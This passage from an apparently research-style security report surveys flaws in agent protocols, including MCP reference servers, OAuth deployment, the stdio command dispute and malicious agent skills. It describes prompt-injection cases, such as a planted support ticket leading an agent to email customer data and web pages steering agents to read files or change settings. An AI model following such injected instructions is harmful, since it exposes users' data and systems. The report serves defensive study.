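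Concluding that developers ignored a specification requires knowing whom it made responsible. AgentThread examined 35 security controls in four protocols and found gaps in 32. In 18 of these, the specification made someone responsible but the library had no mechanism to enforce the control. That figure is an upper limit on how often the responsibility went unmet, because an application can meet it without help from the library. For example, a host that shows a good consent screen satisfies the recommendation about human approval even if the library does not provide one.

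Some omissions involve behavior that the specification recommends but does not require, such as the change notices missing from the Python library, which were only a SHOULD. If the protection is important, the editors can change SHOULD to MUST, but the nearly equal rates of omission in the ten libraries suggest that they would also need to add a test.

When nobody is responsible for preventing a harm, it is not obvious who should be given a test for it. Both servers in the web-page example would pass their own tests. The host's developer could prevent the harm, but neither server's maintainers can make the developer do so.

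MCP's maintainers have begun to assign some of this work. A Security Interest Group examines reported threats and sends each one to the group responsible for it. Under the interest group's charter, the main place to enforce security decisions is in interceptors, components that inspect or block messages at runtime. MCP also makes library maintainers responsible for coordinating security defaults. This division of work could help when several MCP servers share a host. A bridge to A2A is harder, because MCP's groups have no authority over A2A.

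Another approach is to build a limit into the credentials, so that it holds even if the bridge's developer forgets to check. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes credentials whose rights can only become narrower each time one agent passes them to another. This would deal with the excessive delegation that AgentThread found in A2A. It wouldn't stop the agent that follows a web page's instructions to read a private file, because that agent already has permission to read the file.

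## Incidents caused by copied reference code

The libraries in those audits are meant for real products. MCP's maintainers also publish reference servers, which are small, complete programs that show developers how to build their own servers, but many people ran the examples instead. When researchers found flaws in three of these servers, the maintainers released a fix for one, wrote but never released a fix for another, and left the third unchanged.

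### The SQLite server and its forks

SQLite is a small database that runs inside other programs. Anthropic's SQLite server let an agent read and change such a database. The server built database commands by pasting in text it had received, so the database also ran any commands contained in that text. Programmers call this SQL injection. The standard fix, well over a decade old, is to send the text separately so that the database never treats it as a command.

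Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* gives the example of a company whose agent handles customer support tickets. The vulnerability lets an attacker submit a ticket whose text creates a second ticket in the database, already marked as open and containing a prompt injection. The agent trusts open tickets, so it follows the injected instructions and emails customer data to the attacker.

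Trend Micro reported the problem to Anthropic on 11 June 2025. Anthropic had archived the server on 29 May, leaving the code online but unmaintained. It replied that an archived demonstration was out of scope, and it planned no fix. A volunteer had already proposed stricter checks for the server that spring, and a Model Context Protocol maintainer answered that the project had archived it "to reduce maintenance overhead".

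By then, people had forked or copied the code more than 5,000 times. A fork is a copy of a repository that its owner can change independently, so a fix from Anthropic would have reached only the forks whose owners chose to merge it. The number of agents at risk is much less certain. The SQLite server was one of about twenty in a shared repository, and GitHub counts forks of the whole repository, so some of the 5,000 were probably made by people who wanted the Slack server or planned to contribute a correction. Many forks never run. Trend Micro inferred that thousands of agents contain the flaw, but it didn't locate those agents.

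At least one fork is safer than the original. In the Cursor forum post *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, a developer who had read about the flaw in the news says they added tests for SQL injection and released further protection in September 2025.

Trend Micro acknowledges that Anthropic clearly labelled the code as a reference implementation and not for production use, but the earliest users may not have seen such a clear label. Ecosyste.ms' *Model Context Protocol servers* preserves the repository's introductory page, or README, from January 2025. In it, the maintainers call the servers reference implementations that give models "secure, controlled access" to data, then list them without a warning about production use.

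By April 2026 the Model Context Protocol README had a prominent warning that the servers were meant as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions". But a sample configuration further down the page started four servers, including two, for GitHub and Postgres, that the maintainers had archived almost a year earlier. Anyone who pasted in the sample got a Postgres server with a known flaw.

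### The Postgres fix that never reached npm

The reference server for Postgres, a database that companies often use for customer records, was supposed to give agents read-only access. It began a read-only transaction, during which the database refuses any change, and then ran the agent's query. But it accepted several commands in one query, so an agent could end the transaction with one command and change or delete data with the next.

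Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) recommends giving the server a database account with read-only permissions. That would prevent the deletions even with the flaw present. An attacker could still change the settings on a shared connection, for example to make other users' longer queries fail.

A researcher first reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's release. A Datadog engineer found it independently and sent Anthropic a report and a patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April the engineer sent the patch to Zed Industries, which maintained a public fork, and Zed released a fixed version the same day. Anthropic added the fix to its repository and archived the server on 29 May, without publishing a fixed package on npm. It marked the package as deprecated in July.

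The copy was safer than the original, but it helped only people who knew to switch to a package with a different name. In August 2025 the original still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

Downloads of the Postgres server grew after it was deprecated. Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* recorded 81,935 in a month just before the deprecation. Pauly, in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*, gives 100,059 for November 2025 and 312,391 for a month in spring 2026. Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* showed 61,057 a week in April 2026, which is consistent with Pauly's figures. Deprecation doesn't seem to have slowed downloads, but their growth may simply reflect MCP's overall growth, since downloads of MCP's official libraries grew about sevenfold between December 2025 and November 2026.

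Pauly sells a competing product, but his explanation is plausible. Developers badly want to connect agents to their databases. The official package appears first in search results, chatbots recommend it, and it works well enough in a demonstration. The strongest warning is in the archived repository, which someone following an old tutorial has no reason to visit. npm can show a deprecation notice during installation, but the user probably never sees it when an AI application installs the server in the background. The README lists successors for the archived Slack and Brave Search servers, but not for Postgres.

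The sample configuration names no version, so npm gives each new user the latest one. Ecosyste.ms lists that as 0.6.2, which has the flaw. When Pauly wrote, the fix had been in the archived repository for nearly a year but had not been released to npm. In the previous two months, people and automated systems had downloaded the package more than 600,000 times. Most of these downloads may be harmless; Pauly mentions demonstrations, automated tests and new projects.

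Attackers also imitate the names of abandoned packages that are still popular. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a malicious npm package with almost the same name as the Postgres server. As soon as anyone installed it, it used an install script to send the computer's name to an outsider. npm began blocking such scripts by default the following month.

### How far the Git server's fix travelled

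Agents use the Git server to inspect and change the history of a software project. The server's owner could restrict it to one project's folder, but the server never checked agents' requests against that restriction. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes this flaw and two related ones. A prompt injection in a web page or a project's documentation could lead an agent to read or delete files elsewhere on the computer. If the agent could also write files, as most coding agents can, the attacker could run code.

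Cyata reported the first problems on 24 June 2025, and the next day Anthropic classed the report as informative, meaning it didn't accept the problems as a vulnerability. Anthropic reopened the report in July after Cyata demonstrated more serious consequences, accepted it in September and released a fix in December. The seven-day deadline for critical bugs in Tier 1 libraries doesn't cover reference servers, and it isn't clear that these flaws were critical. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026), GitHub rated them medium and GitLab rated them high because the two use different versions of the same scoring system.

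Both the Git and SQLite servers carried the reference label, but Anthropic fixed only the Git server, one of the seven it still maintained. Pauly suggests that Anthropic kept the servers that posed no real security risk and archived those that handled passwords for outside systems. The Git server's flaws count against the idea that the servers Anthropic kept posed no real risk.

Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, called the Git server "the one developers are expected to copy". Anyone who newly installs it by following the README gets the fixed version. A developer who specified an older version has to change the version number, and one who pasted the code into a product has to hear about the flaw, recognise the code and fix it by hand. Neither Cyata nor SiliconANGLE estimates how many developers pasted the code. The fix also removed the tool that creates new repositories, so anyone who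 relied on that tool had a reason to keep the old version. Researchers could measure the problem by searching public code for the faulty functions, as Fischer and colleagues did for Stack Overflow snippets in Android apps.

Shared code can also spread a repair quickly, as it did in the first days after Heartbleed. Under the Model Context Protocol security policy, maintainers who receive a report about one official SDK check whether the SDKs for other programming languages have the same flaw, so that maintainers can release all the fixes together. Coordinated releases do little, however, for people who copied an example.

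### Flaws that nobody copied

Similar flaws in a reference server and another server don't always come from copying. In September 2026, Amazon disclosed in AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) that its own Postgres server also had a way around its read-only mode, which could let an attacker run programs on the database's computer. The notice doesn't mention Anthropic's server, and the flaw was in a component that checks queries, which Anthropic's server didn't have. Two teams can easily make similar mistakes, because it is hard to let an agent write its own queries while preventing all changes to the database.

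He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, collected a broader set of cases from the CVE database, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They found 119 records mentioning MCP up to February 2026 and kept 24 after removing duplicates, unconfirmed reports and the many records in which the initials stood for something else. Eleven of the 24 vulnerabilities were in servers, eight in clients and five in SDKs. The Git server accounted for three and the TypeScript SDK for two.

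In 18 cases a program failed to check its input properly. Three came from subjects the early specification left open. In one of these, a malicious web page could reach an MCP server running on the visitor's own computer, because the TypeScript SDK didn't protect its web connections against this kind of attack. He and colleagues conclude that gaps in the specification seem to have allowed unsafe defaults. That fits the TypeScript case well, but it can't explain most of the others, since programmers don't need a specification to know that a server restricted to one folder should stay in it.

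The set doesn't record which programs contained copied code. It also depends on what people chose to report, and He and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the whole ecosystem from it. They have no category for SQL injection, so the SQLite and Postgres flaws, two of the best-known cases, are apparently missing.

Security companies also choose which cases to publicise, and a flaw in Anthropic's official code gets more attention than the same flaw in an obscure server. Trend Micro, Datadog and Cyata demonstrated what an attacker could do, but none reported a victim. Their accounts are good evidence of how vulnerable code spreads and how slowly some of it gets repaired, but not of how much harm has followed.

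### Who should check the command that starts a server

The largest dispute about inherited MCP code concerns the SDKs. An MCP server can run on the same computer as the AI application and exchange messages with it directly through stdio (standard input and output). To start the server, the SDK passes a command from the application's settings to the operating system. The SDK doesn't check that the command starts an MCP server. If it starts a different program, the application gets an error, but that program has already run.

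This works as intended while the computer's owner writes the settings. It is dangerous when somebody else can change them.

In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described this as a design flaw that anyone building on the official SDKs inherits. OX's strongest evidence is the number of separate teams that left the command unprotected. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* names 14 affected products. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, let people who could reach its settings page run commands on its server. In the coding tool Windsurf, a malicious web page could lead the AI assistant to change the settings without any action by the user. OX says it ran commands on six live platforms and got a test server into several marketplaces.

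Other researchers had found the same kind of flaw in MCP Inspector, the project's own testing tool. If even the protocol's developers could overlook the danger, it seems unrealistic to expect every other developer to remember it. OX therefore asked Anthropic to change the SDKs, for example by letting them start only commands on an approved list, and said this would instantly protect every product downstream. Each product would still have had to upgrade, but changing the SDKs once would have been far less work than the more than 30 separate reports OX made.

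According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected, that it was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking input. The fullest version of this argument is in the project's security policy, which says that stdio is meant to start programs and that a malicious server can already run any code once somebody has started it. The policy adds that the SDK's "stdio transport is not a sandbox", meaning that it does not confine the server. Stdio even has a security advantage, since the server doesn't need to accept network connections. An SDK also has no way to determine whether the owner or a stranger supplied a command, but the application can.

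OX's results help Anthropic's case here. Flowise and Upsonic, two of the affected products, already had lists of approved commands, but OX got around both because some approved programs can be told to run any other program. A developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* also pointed out that an attacker who controls both the command and the server can use an ordinary command and put the malicious code in the server. According to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, LangChain and Microsoft took the same position as Anthropic, and their main argument was flexibility.

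Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* does have a rule about these commands. A client that offers one-click installation of local servers MUST show the user the exact command, warn that it is dangerous and get approval before running it. Clients SHOULD also run the server in a sandbox. But the mandatory steps don't clearly apply to a settings page that strangers can reach over the web, which was the more common problem in OX's list.

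In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Ben Hirschberg (2026), chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, accepts that the affected products had real bugs but rejects OX's description of the cause. He points out that developers' computers are full of settings files that contain commands. Jupyter, which many data scientists use, has started programs this way since about 2015, and nobody calls that a critical flaw. He thinks it is more useful to compare how strongly each tool guards against unwanted commands.

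| Where the command comes from | Safeguard | Hirschberg's rating |
|---|---|---|
| direnv, which sets up a project folder | Asks again after any change to the file | Strong |
| Tasks in the code editor VS Code | One approval for each folder | Medium |
| Local MCP servers in Claude Desktop and Cursor | Approval of each server, and a restart | Medium |
| npm install scripts | An option to turn them off | Weak |
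| The start-up command of a development container | None | None |

Hirschberg concedes that AI agents undermine an assumption behind all of these tools, that a person has looked at the file before the command runs. An agent can now write the file after reading a malicious web page. He suggests that MCP could copy direnv, which stores a fingerprint of the file the user approved and asks for approval again if the file changes.

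Both companies sell products that detect this kind of attack. OX's list of products is more informative than its headline numbers. An application built on the SDKs is exposed only if an outsider can influence the command, so 150 million downloads are a poor guide to how many applications are at risk.

### The dispute since April 2026

Hirschberg's comparison with npm was fair when he made it. Three months later, however, npm changed its default, which it had defended for a decade much as Anthropic defends stdio. That change weakens the argument that a behaviour is acceptable because other tools share it. The two cases still differ, because npm ran scripts from packages the developer had never chosen, whereas somebody normally chooses each MCP server.

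MCP's maintainers haven't adopted OX's view. In August 2026 their guidance still described stdio as "not inherently vulnerable". But according to Model Context Protocol, the project's Security Interest Group lists the isolation of local servers as a subject it shares with the group responsible for connections, so some change may still come from these groups.

By August, OX's advisory clearly named a fixed release for only one of the 14 products, LiteLLM. DocsGPT and Letta had fixed the services they host themselves, and Upsonic had added a warning. Parts of the advisory may be out of date. It describes every version of Bisheng as vulnerable, although OX had earlier listed that product as patched. OX also lists Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code among the tools whose makers regard the behaviour as expected. These tools ask for at least one approval before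 the settings change, but users may not understand what they are approving.

One small client library, llmist, has the sort of default OX wanted. According to its *MCP Security*, the library starts a server only if the command is one of eight common launchers or the developer has marked the server as trusted. That would stop a crude attack, but the eight launchers include npx, which downloads and runs packages. Npx was one of the programs OX used to get around Flowise's and Upsonic's lists.

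A fingerprint like direnv's would be a better default for a coding assistant such as Windsurf, because it would alert the user to changed settings before anything ran. It wouldn't protect a web service like LangFlow, where the attacker enters the command and could approve it too. The service's developers have to prevent outsiders from choosing commands, or confine the processes those commands start. An SDK could make that easier by disabling local servers until the application turns them on, though the many developers who use them safely would have to add a line of code.

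## Surveys of deployed tool servers and registries

The Postgres and Git cases show how a flaw can spread, but researchers picked them because something had gone wrong. To find out what developers usually do, researchers need to count practices across deployed servers. MCP's authorisation rules, which govern who may use a server, are a good subject for this because the maintainers have rewritten them several times and outsiders can see part of the result.

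### How the authorisation rules changed

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, didn't require remote servers to check who was calling. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, attribute this to MCP starting as a way to connect programs on one computer.

The March 2025 revision adopted OAuth, in which a login service gives the client a token to show to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* allowed the login service to run separately from the tool server, but directed clients to look for the login details at the tool server's web address. In practice, anyone who published a tool therefore seemed to need a login service too.

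Aaron Parecki, who edits OAuth standards and works for the login company Okta, objected about a week later in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (Parecki, 2025). He pointed out that OAuth has long allowed one organisation to issue tokens and another to accept them. A tool server needed only to publish a small file naming its login service. He also wanted each token to work with only one server.

Parecki's other concern was dynamic registration, which lets an unknown client sign itself up with a login service. MCP needs something like this because a client's developer can't register in advance with every server that users might choose. But the sign-up address has to accept requests from anyone, and the process leaves no record of who developed the client. Parecki suggested limiting dynamic registration to login services that serve only MCP, or copying the social network Bluesky, where a client identifies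 itself with a web address that its developer controls.

| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth adopted; login details at the server's own address; dynamic registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Servers name their login service; each token is for one server |
| November 2025 | Clients should identify themselves by web address; dynamic registration becomes a MAY |
| July 2026 | Clients check which login service replied, and register again if a server moves to a new one |

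The June changes came eleven weeks after Parecki's post, whereas the average standard in Simcoe's study of the IETF took more than two years. MCP's maintainers had a head start, because the format for the file that names the login service had been in development since 2016 and became an RFC that April.

Library code may have taken longer to change. Descope (2025), which sells login software, says in a guide that libraries and reference implementations often still assume that the tool server runs the login service. Descope has since updated the guide for the July 2026 revision, but this passage may be left over from an earlier version.

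Authorisation as a whole is still OPTIONAL in the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 text, as it was in the March text. Servers that support it over the web SHOULD follow the OAuth rules. Local servers SHOULD NOT, and should instead take their credentials from the environment (the settings a program inherits when it starts). None of the six requirements that Descope lists for July 2026 makes authorisation compulsory.

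There is a reasonable case for leaving authorisation optional. A server that gives out public weather forecasts has nothing to protect, but it would breach a universal requirement if it omitted authorisation. A narrower rule could cover only servers with private data, but a conformance test can't determine which data is private. Currently, an operator who leaves a payroll server open to the internet breaks the general duty to "implement proper access controls" but none of the detailed OAuth rules, which apply only to servers that support authorisation.

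### Why a token has to name its server

Suppose a company uses one login service for its payroll server and several other tools. An employee connects an AI application to a recipe server that belongs to an attacker.

1. The recipe server directs the client to the company's login service.
2. The employee approves the login, and the service issues a token with no server named in it.
3. The client sends the token to the recipe server.
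4. The attacker copies the token and sends it to the payroll server.
5. The payroll server finds that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, so it returns the employee's pay records.

Since June 2025, a client requesting a token has had to specify, in the `resource` field, which server it wants to use. The login service writes that name into the token as its audience. In the last step, the payroll server would find the recipe server's address in the token and MUST reject the token.

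This protection works only if the client, the login service and the server all implement it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that it depends on the login service supporting the field, and tells clients to send the field regardless. If the login service ignores the field, a strict payroll server will reject honest employees too. The quickest way to get logins working is to drop the audience check, which causes no visible problems.

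The same page forbids a server from passing the client's token to another service it calls. A calendar server that needs Google's data, for example, has to get a separate token from Google.

### Where the 8.5 per cent figure comes from

The widely repeated statistic that only 8.5 per cent of MCP servers use OAuth comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey that the security company Astrix published on 15 October 2025. Astrix searched GitHub for MCP servers, downloaded the README files of 5,205 repositories and had a language model sort the credentials they mentioned.

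| Credential mentioned in the README | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| API keys and other long-lived tokens | 53% |
| OAuth | 8.5% |
| Some credential, type unclear | 26.4% |

Among servers whose credential type the model could identify, OAuth's share was therefore about 14 per cent. The headline number of servers is uncertain. Skverer reports that about 30 per cent of the downloaded repositories were not real servers, and that the collection covered about 19 per cent of an estimated 20,000, which would be 3,800. The sample also favours popular projects, because GitHub returns only the first 1,000 results of a search and Astrix sorted them by stars.

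Astrix's survey didn't measure whether servers follow MCP's authorisation rules. Those rules cover the client's login to the server, whereas a README mostly explains how the server logs in to something else, such as GitHub or a database. Many of the servers also run locally, and under the specification local servers shouldn't use MCP's OAuth procedure. Astrix found that 79 per cent of the API keys reached the server through environment variables and presented this as a weakness, but the specification recommends it for local servers.

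By March 2026, the scope of Astrix's figure was being overstated. *Only 8.5% of MCP Servers Use OAuth* (Dumbris, 2026) described it as covering enterprise deployments and "actual runtime behavior", but Astrix had examined neither.

Skverer attributes the result to developers copying the official examples. Anthropic's first sample servers used long-lived tokens for GitHub and GitLab and a plain username and password for Postgres, and by the time the maintainers corrected them, Skverer says, the pattern "had already taken hold". This is plausible, given how many people ran and forked those servers, but at least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many of the services behind the servers don't support OAuth, so the server's developer has to ask for an API key. Separating the two explanations would require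 looking only at services that support both OAuth and API keys.

### What live servers do

Zhou and colleagues tested running servers instead. They searched FOFA and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet, and found 28,715 addresses that looked like MCP servers. They sent each an MCP handshake, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that 99 were MCP servers.

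| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The figures for OAuth use, 8.5 per cent and then 30 per cent seven months later, don't show a trend, because Astrix read descriptions of mostly popular projects while Zhou and colleagues contacted servers. The newer figures are much better evidence about remote servers, but they leave out servers on private networks and many behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which probably have stricter access controls on average.

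Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the 40 per cent of servers without a check and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, and anybody who connected could search more than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses. They don't say how many servers they looked at, so readers can't estimate how many others are like it.

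The researchers then examined how well servers used OAuth. Of the 2,428 servers that used it, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, which the researchers needed to automate their tests. They discarded duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict company access controls, and tested the remaining 119. All 119 had at least one flaw, for a total of 325.

The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, let anyone register a client with any return address, which is where the login service sends a code after a successful login. An attacker can register their own address and send the victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim logs in and approves, the code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. In 72 cases the consent page didn't show the return address, so even a careful user had no way to notice.

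Under MCP's text, the login service MUST check that the return address matches one the client registered. The attacker's address passes this check because the attacker registered it. The text also calls for precautions against untrusted addresses but leaves the choice of precautions to the implementer. These servers used the feature much as the March 2025 text recommended, and they had the kind of problem Parecki had warned about a week after that text appeared.

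In 81 of the 119 servers, many of which also had the registration flaw, the login service didn't require PKCE, which uses a one-time secret to make a stolen code useless to anyone except the client that started the login. MCP has required clients to use PKCE since March 2025. The specification was clear on this point, and the developers of the login services either overlooked the check or left it out.

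Zhou and colleagues found flaws in all 119 MCP servers they tested, but OAuth has a poor record elsewhere too. They cite an earlier test by Philippaerts and others of 100 ordinary OAuth providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat open. Attacks that removed or weakened PKCE succeeded against 43 per cent of the providers that supported it and 68 per cent of the 119 MCP servers. MCP's developers may be doing somewhat worse than usual, though how Zhou and colleagues chose their sample could also explain the difference.

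None of their tests checked whether a server rejects a token meant for another server, so uptake of the most important June 2025 change is unknown. There is some evidence on the November 2025 change, which moved dynamic registration from a SHOULD to a MAY. In a May 2026 study, 46 per cent of OAuth servers still advertised it. Zhou and colleagues think developers choose it because ready-made OAuth software includes it. Some operators may also keep it because older clients have no other way to register.

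Parecki's (2026) talk *Evolution, not Revolution*, given at a developers' conference in April 2026, included a slide that read "Specs are not good tutorials!", followed by a tangle of more than a dozen OAuth documents. A developer who wants to follow MCP's authorisation rules must also follow several of those documents.

### Flaws in the code of published servers

Two security companies searched for ordinary programming mistakes in servers' source code. Oliveira and Fiser report in *Hunt Them All* on Trend Micro's scan of 19,077 public GitHub repositories. They used AI agents to look for flaws and then remove false alarms, and reviewed the last stage by hand.

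| Stage | Suspected flaws |
|---|---|
| First scan of all the repositories | 17,558 |
| After a second check by the same model | just over 15,000 |
| Random sample of these | 2,287 |
| Left after a check of the sample by another model | 438 |
| Exploitable, according to human reviewers | 93 |

Only about 4 per cent of the sampled flags were real. In more than half of the 438 cases that went to human reviewers, the agent had ignored the surrounding code. For example, it might report that an attacker could change a database through a tool meant to let users do so.

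Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 repositories are exploitable, with a range of 600 to 1,650. They get this number by applying the 4 per cent to 19,000 repositories, but the 4 per cent is a share of flags. Applied to the 15,000 flags, it gives about 610 flaws. The number of vulnerable repositories would be smaller, because the 93 confirmed flaws came from 68 repositories. On the other hand, nobody reviewed the 1,849 flags that the second model rejected, and some of those may be real.

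SQL injection was the most common confirmed flaw, at 26 per cent, followed by flaws that let an attacker run commands (22.5 per cent) or reach files outside the intended folder (19 per cent). Anthropic's SQLite and Git servers had SQL injection and file-access flaws, though that doesn't establish that other servers copied them. Oliveira and Fiser didn't count a missing login as a flaw, because most MCP servers lack one. They told their agent to ignore missing logins, but it still reported them in 17 per cent of cases.

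They also looked for signs that AI had written the code, such as emoji, decorative dividers and large numbers of error-handling blocks, and estimated that AI helped with at least 20 per cent of the repositories. Among those with confirmed flaws, 42.6 per cent had such signs. This is weak evidence that AI-written servers are less secure. A large project is likely to contain more error-handling blocks and more mistakes, and the contributor records suggest the opposite, since AI bots had contributed to 8.3 per cent of all the repositories but only 3 per cent of the exploitable ones.

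The low confirmation rate is a reason to be careful with surveys that stop at the first stage. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) reported that an automated audit had flagged nearly 8 per cent of repositories as possibly malicious. VirusTotal called the audit preliminary and noted that careless code can closely resemble malicious code.

Akamai reviewed about 300 official servers with an AI-supported tool and described flaws in three. The server for the Apache Pinot database accepted requests from any network that could reach it, required no login, and checked only that each query began with the word SELECT. StarTree, which maintains the server, added OAuth as an option two weeks after Akamai contacted it. Apache patched an SQL injection flaw in the server for its Doris database. Alibaba decided not to fix a server that gave out details of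 a database's structure without requiring a login.

Akamai doesn't say how many servers it cleared or how many lesser problems it found, so three out of 300 isn't a failure rate. Its researchers had expected a common baseline of security and were surprised by how much the specification leaves to developers. The Pinot case fits that complaint, because MCP allows a server to run without a login. The Doris case fits less well, because its developers had built a login check and a query checker but forgot to check the field that held the database's name.

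### What registries check before they list something

A registry's operators can refuse an entry before anyone installs it, which the editors of a specification and the maintainers of a library can't do. The operators of the official MCP registry use this power mainly to check that publishers are entitled to the names they use. According to Model Context Protocol, publishers must prove they control a name through a GitHub account, a domain or a website. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026) also lists a check that the publisher owns the package. A stranger can't publish a server under a bank's name, but a similar-looking name may well get through.

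Under its moderation policy, the official Model Context Protocol registry removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". It relies on package registries such as npm to examine the code first, and on downstream catalogues such as GitHub's to examine it afterwards. The protocol lets those catalogues add ratings and scan results to each entry but doesn't require it. A server that runs remotely may have no package for npm to scan, which leaves only the downstream catalogue to examine it.

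OX Security submitted a malicious trial server to 11 marketplaces to test them. Nine accepted it, without any review according to OX's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*. Only GitHub's registry blocked it, and OX's summary doesn't give the result for the eleventh. One submission per marketplace is a small test, but nine acceptances suggest that careful review was not the norm. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) had already blamed the lack of vetting for a range of ways to hijack servers.

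Skill marketplaces have had more serious security problems. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file of instructions for an agent, and often some scripts. The agent follows the instructions with whatever access it already has. ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, once required publishers to have only a SKILL.md file and a week-old account. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

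According to Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, the findings from these early campaigns led ClawHub to work with VirusTotal. OpenClaw now has every skill scanned, but only after publication. ClawHub blocks skills rated malicious and leaves suspicious ones available with a warning. The operators tightened the rule only after an attack, as happened with npm's install scripts.

### How many skills are malicious

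Published counts of malicious skills differ widely. For ClawHub alone, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 and *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703, compared with the 1,184 from the February campaign. The 76 are only those the researchers had time to check by hand.

The results of broader scans also differ. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected 4,287 suspicious skills from a set of 98,380 and ran them in isolation. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covered three marketplaces, including Lobehub and Skills.sh, and had people review a sample of what its program flagged. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned skills from the ClawHub and skillsmp marketplaces in July and August 2026.

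| Study | Skills | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious when run | 157 | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | Malicious code hidden behind a useful function | 82 | 0.06% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Rated malicious or suspicious by a model | 338 | 5.4% |

The first two studies give minimum numbers, because only some of the suspected cases were confirmed. The third probably overstates the danger. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were hacking tools openly offered as such, which security testers use legitimately, and human review of the flagged skills was unfinished. But Pandey and colleagues read 140 of the skills rated harmless and found no threats the model had missed. They left out the most popular skills and those that nobody uses, so their 5.4 per cent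 doesn't describe either marketplace as a whole.

A few attackers account for much of the malicious activity. Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1 per cent of what they found to one actor. The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Closing an account can remove hundreds of malicious skills at once, but the attacker can easily open another.

### Whether admission rules fill the gap

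Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 6.6 per cent of listings on skillsmp, which says it scans skills when users install them, and in 3.6 per cent on ClawHub. They conclude that "no gating policy is visible in these rates", meaning that the rates do not show stricter admission keeping malicious entries out. They warn against ranking the two marketplaces, because they sampled them differently, and ClawHub's rate had been 6.3 per cent before they added more of its listings. A scan of 2,512 skills from Skills.sh flagged none, but at the overall rate in that study, a sample of that size would contain only one or two hidden malicious skills on average.

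Marketplaces look mainly for malice, while the safety norms in a specification mostly concern carelessness. The skill format has a field in which an author can list the tools a skill uses. In at least one major agent, this field only removes the approval prompts for those tools and does not limit the skill's access. Of the 6,061 skills whose details Pandey and colleagues could read, 770 had the field filled in, and 457 of those lists understated what the skill could do. A marketplace could compare the list with the skill's scripts before accepting the skill, but the format does not require this.

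A check at admission also goes out of date. Among skills that depend on other software, 99 per cent left at least one dependency without a fixed version, so the code that runs next month may differ from the code a scanner examined. *MalSkillBench* found that 86 per cent of its malicious skills told the user or the agent to install a fake "prerequisite" first. A scanner that examines only the skill's own folder may find nothing but that instruction.

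So far, registries make publishers prove that they own a name, the one norm they enforce that specifications and libraries can't. They also remove malware, usually after a report or a scan identifies it. They do little about weak logins or excessive access. They could do more for remote servers, because some of the rules are easy to test from outside. Before listing a server, for instance, a registry could try to use it without logging in, or send it a token issued for a different server and refuse the listing if the server accepted the token.

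Such a test would reach only operators who want a listing. Zhou and colleagues found the servers they surveyed through internet search engines. The company whose customer database was open to everyone thought its server was private, so it had no reason to submit the server to a registry.

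## How agent-protocol projects and public bodies now write their rules

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) change the protocol and their own procedures through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). The MCP index listed 46 SEPs in late November 2026, at least ten of them about procedure. Every author has to explain what problem the proposal solves, and the maintainers can reject a proposal for a weak explanation alone. The proposals are therefore a good record of what people in the project thought was going wrong. They are much weaker evidence of whether the new procedures work, since most of those procedures are under a year old.

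One example is the policy on retiring old features. According to Model Context Protocol, developers couldn't tell whether "deprecated" and "soft-deprecated" meant different things, and the maintainers had no policy to cite when someone asked when an old type of connection would be removed. Large companies complained at a maintainers' meeting that supporting old versions forever was "corrosive tech debt". Supporting old versions is also a security problem, because a program that still accepts one may also accept its weaker rules, as browsers and servers did with SSL 3.0.

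### From a prototype to a final rule

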